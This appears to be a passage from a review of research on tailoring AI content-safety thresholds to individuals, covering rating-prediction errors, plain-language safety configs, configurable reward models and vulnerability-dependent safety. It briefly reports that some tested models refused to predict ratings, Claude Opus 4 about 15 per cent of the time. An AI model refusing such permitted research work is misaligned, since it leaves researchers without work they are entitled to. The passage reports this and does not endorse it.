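The researchers tried three ways of adapting a model to a person. The most direct was to show a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude, examples of requests with the person's ratings. Another was to have GPT-4.1 summarise the person's values from those ratings, then use the summary to predict new ones. The third was to adjust SafetyAnalyst, a specialised model that lists a request's possible harms and benefits, to match how heavily the person weighs each of them. For comparison, the researchers also adapted the models to everyone's average ratings. The table gives the average error in predicting an individual's rating, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

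| Model and method | Adapted to the average | Adapted to the individual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, examples | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1, summary of values | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5, examples | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, examples | 26.1 | 20.9 |
| SafetyAnalyst | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Random guesses were off by 38.6 points on average, and GPT-4.1 was off by 26.3 with no ratings to learn from. Showing the model the average ratings barely helped, while showing it the person's own ratings cut the error by about a quarter. WildGuard, a model designed to flag unsafe requests, did slightly worse than random guessing when the researchers used its yes-or-no verdicts (40.3) and slightly better when they used its probabilities (36.4).

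These gains don't show whether people differ along one dimension or many. Much of the improvement may come from learning each person's overall strictness. People's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, knowing each person's average would cut GPT-4.1's error from 25.4 to about 23, which is a little under half of the improvement. The rest could come from specific sensitivities, or from habits such as giving many ratings of exactly 0.

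One result hints at specific sensitivities. When the models had only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, they predicted better if those ratings were for requests similar to the new one. Similar examples didn't help when the models had average ratings instead, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from making a request's severity easier to judge. It seems that a person's ratings of requests about drugs, for example, predict their reaction to other requests about drugs better than a random selection of their ratings does. With 50 examples the advantage disappeared, probably because a random half of the available requests usually includes some similar ones.

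An error of nearly 20 points is still large, but some of it is unavoidable because people often rate equivalent requests differently themselves. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Some of the tested models also sometimes refused to make a prediction, and Claude Opus 4 did so about 15 per cent of the time.

### Telling the model the rules

A developer can state people's thresholds instead of estimating them. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained language models to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce. The developer puts the config in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and can change it without retraining.

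For training, they either allowed or banned each of eight risk categories, including violence and privacy violations. They worded each of the 256 combinations in ten ways, which made 2,560 configs. They gave each of the models' answers a large penalty for each banned risk it contained, a medium one for failing to answer the question, and a small one for each allowed risk. They then trained the models to prefer answers with low penalties. An answer containing violence could therefore be good under one config and bad under another.

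This treats every category as separate. A config that allows violence but bans sexual content is no harder to write than one that allows or bans both, so Ana's preferences pose no special problem. But the training configs can only allow or ban a category, and many people want some violence rather than all or none.

Zhang and colleagues had professional testers write five realistic configs, with 40 requests for each, to see whether the models could follow more detailed rules. One config, for a game developer, allowed blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions, banned alcohol, which rarely appears in lists of harmful content. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model described one that served juice, coffee and tea.

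Human judges found that 77 per cent of the trained model's answers were helpful and followed the config, while 8 per cent were helpful but broke it. For the comparison model, which was given five examples but had no special training, the figures were 64.5 and 23.5 per cent. The trained model performed worst on requests that a config only partly allowed, such as a request for a scene containing violence, which the config permitted, and sex, which it banned.

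Zhang and colleagues want only authorised people, such as an organisation's safety experts, to submit configs, and they want the company that provides the model to review each one. Otherwise a user could write a config that allows instructions for making weapons.

Later work has made the rules more detailed and easier to use in training. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) introduces PACT, a system that reasons through a hierarchy of risk categories and can respond differently to each. It also describes earlier work by Si and colleagues, in which a special marker switches a model between constructive, unfiltered and refusing modes. This is closer to a single dial, although its settings are styles of response rather than levels of severity.

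*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a reward model that takes a config and gives a graded score. Most filters that can follow a changeable policy give only a verdict such as safe or unsafe, which doesn't show whether a model in training is getting closer to an acceptable answer. In principle, a system could estimate Ana's thresholds from a few questions, write them up as a config and use the reward model to pick answers for her. The *PluriHarms* results suggest that writing them up would lose some information, since GPT-4.1 predicted people's ratings less accurately from a written summary than from the ratings themselves.

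### Guessing from who people are

If a model has no answers from a new user, it could start from the user's age, gender or religion. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) takes a related approach, adjusting an image generator to a profile of the user's demographic and psychological characteristics.

One objection is that this stereotypes people. It would be patronising for a chatbot to leave out a sex scene because the user is a religious woman, even if religious women were stricter on average. She might also never find out what was left out. *PluriHarms* warns that its findings about traits could be misused to profile people in this way.

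Demographics also don't predict a person's toxicity threshold very well. When Kumar and colleagues gave each demographic group its own threshold, grouping by age helped most, raising accuracy from 37 to 44 per cent. Grouping by politics didn't help, and grouping by race made accuracy slightly worse. Giving each person their own threshold raised accuracy to 68 per cent, although individual thresholds were more likely to fit noise. Asking people a few direct questions would probably be more accurate and less insulting than guessing from their demographics.

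### What people prefer and what is safe for them

Even a perfect preference model would predict only what people choose. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might keep choosing answers with strict diet tips, and the model would learn to provide more of them. Conversely, a man who hates medical images might be better off seeing a picture of a dangerous mole.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied how much the safety of an answer depends on who gets it. They put ordinary questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in each field wrote profiles of imaginary people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for a person with one of these profiles.

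The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people. For people with low vulnerability, they were at least as safe as for the generic user.

The researchers then added one, three or five personal details to the questions, since real users often say something about themselves. With five details, the score for highly vulnerable people rose to nearly 4, still about a point below the generic rating. It made little difference whether the details were the ones users said they would share or the ones professionals thought most important, partly because the two lists were similar.

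No human experts checked the AI model's ratings, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The study also covers advice, not violent or sexual content. But it identifies a risk that no preference model would detect from a user's tolerance for sex, violence, hate or gore, because bad advice about paying off a debt, for example, contains none of them.
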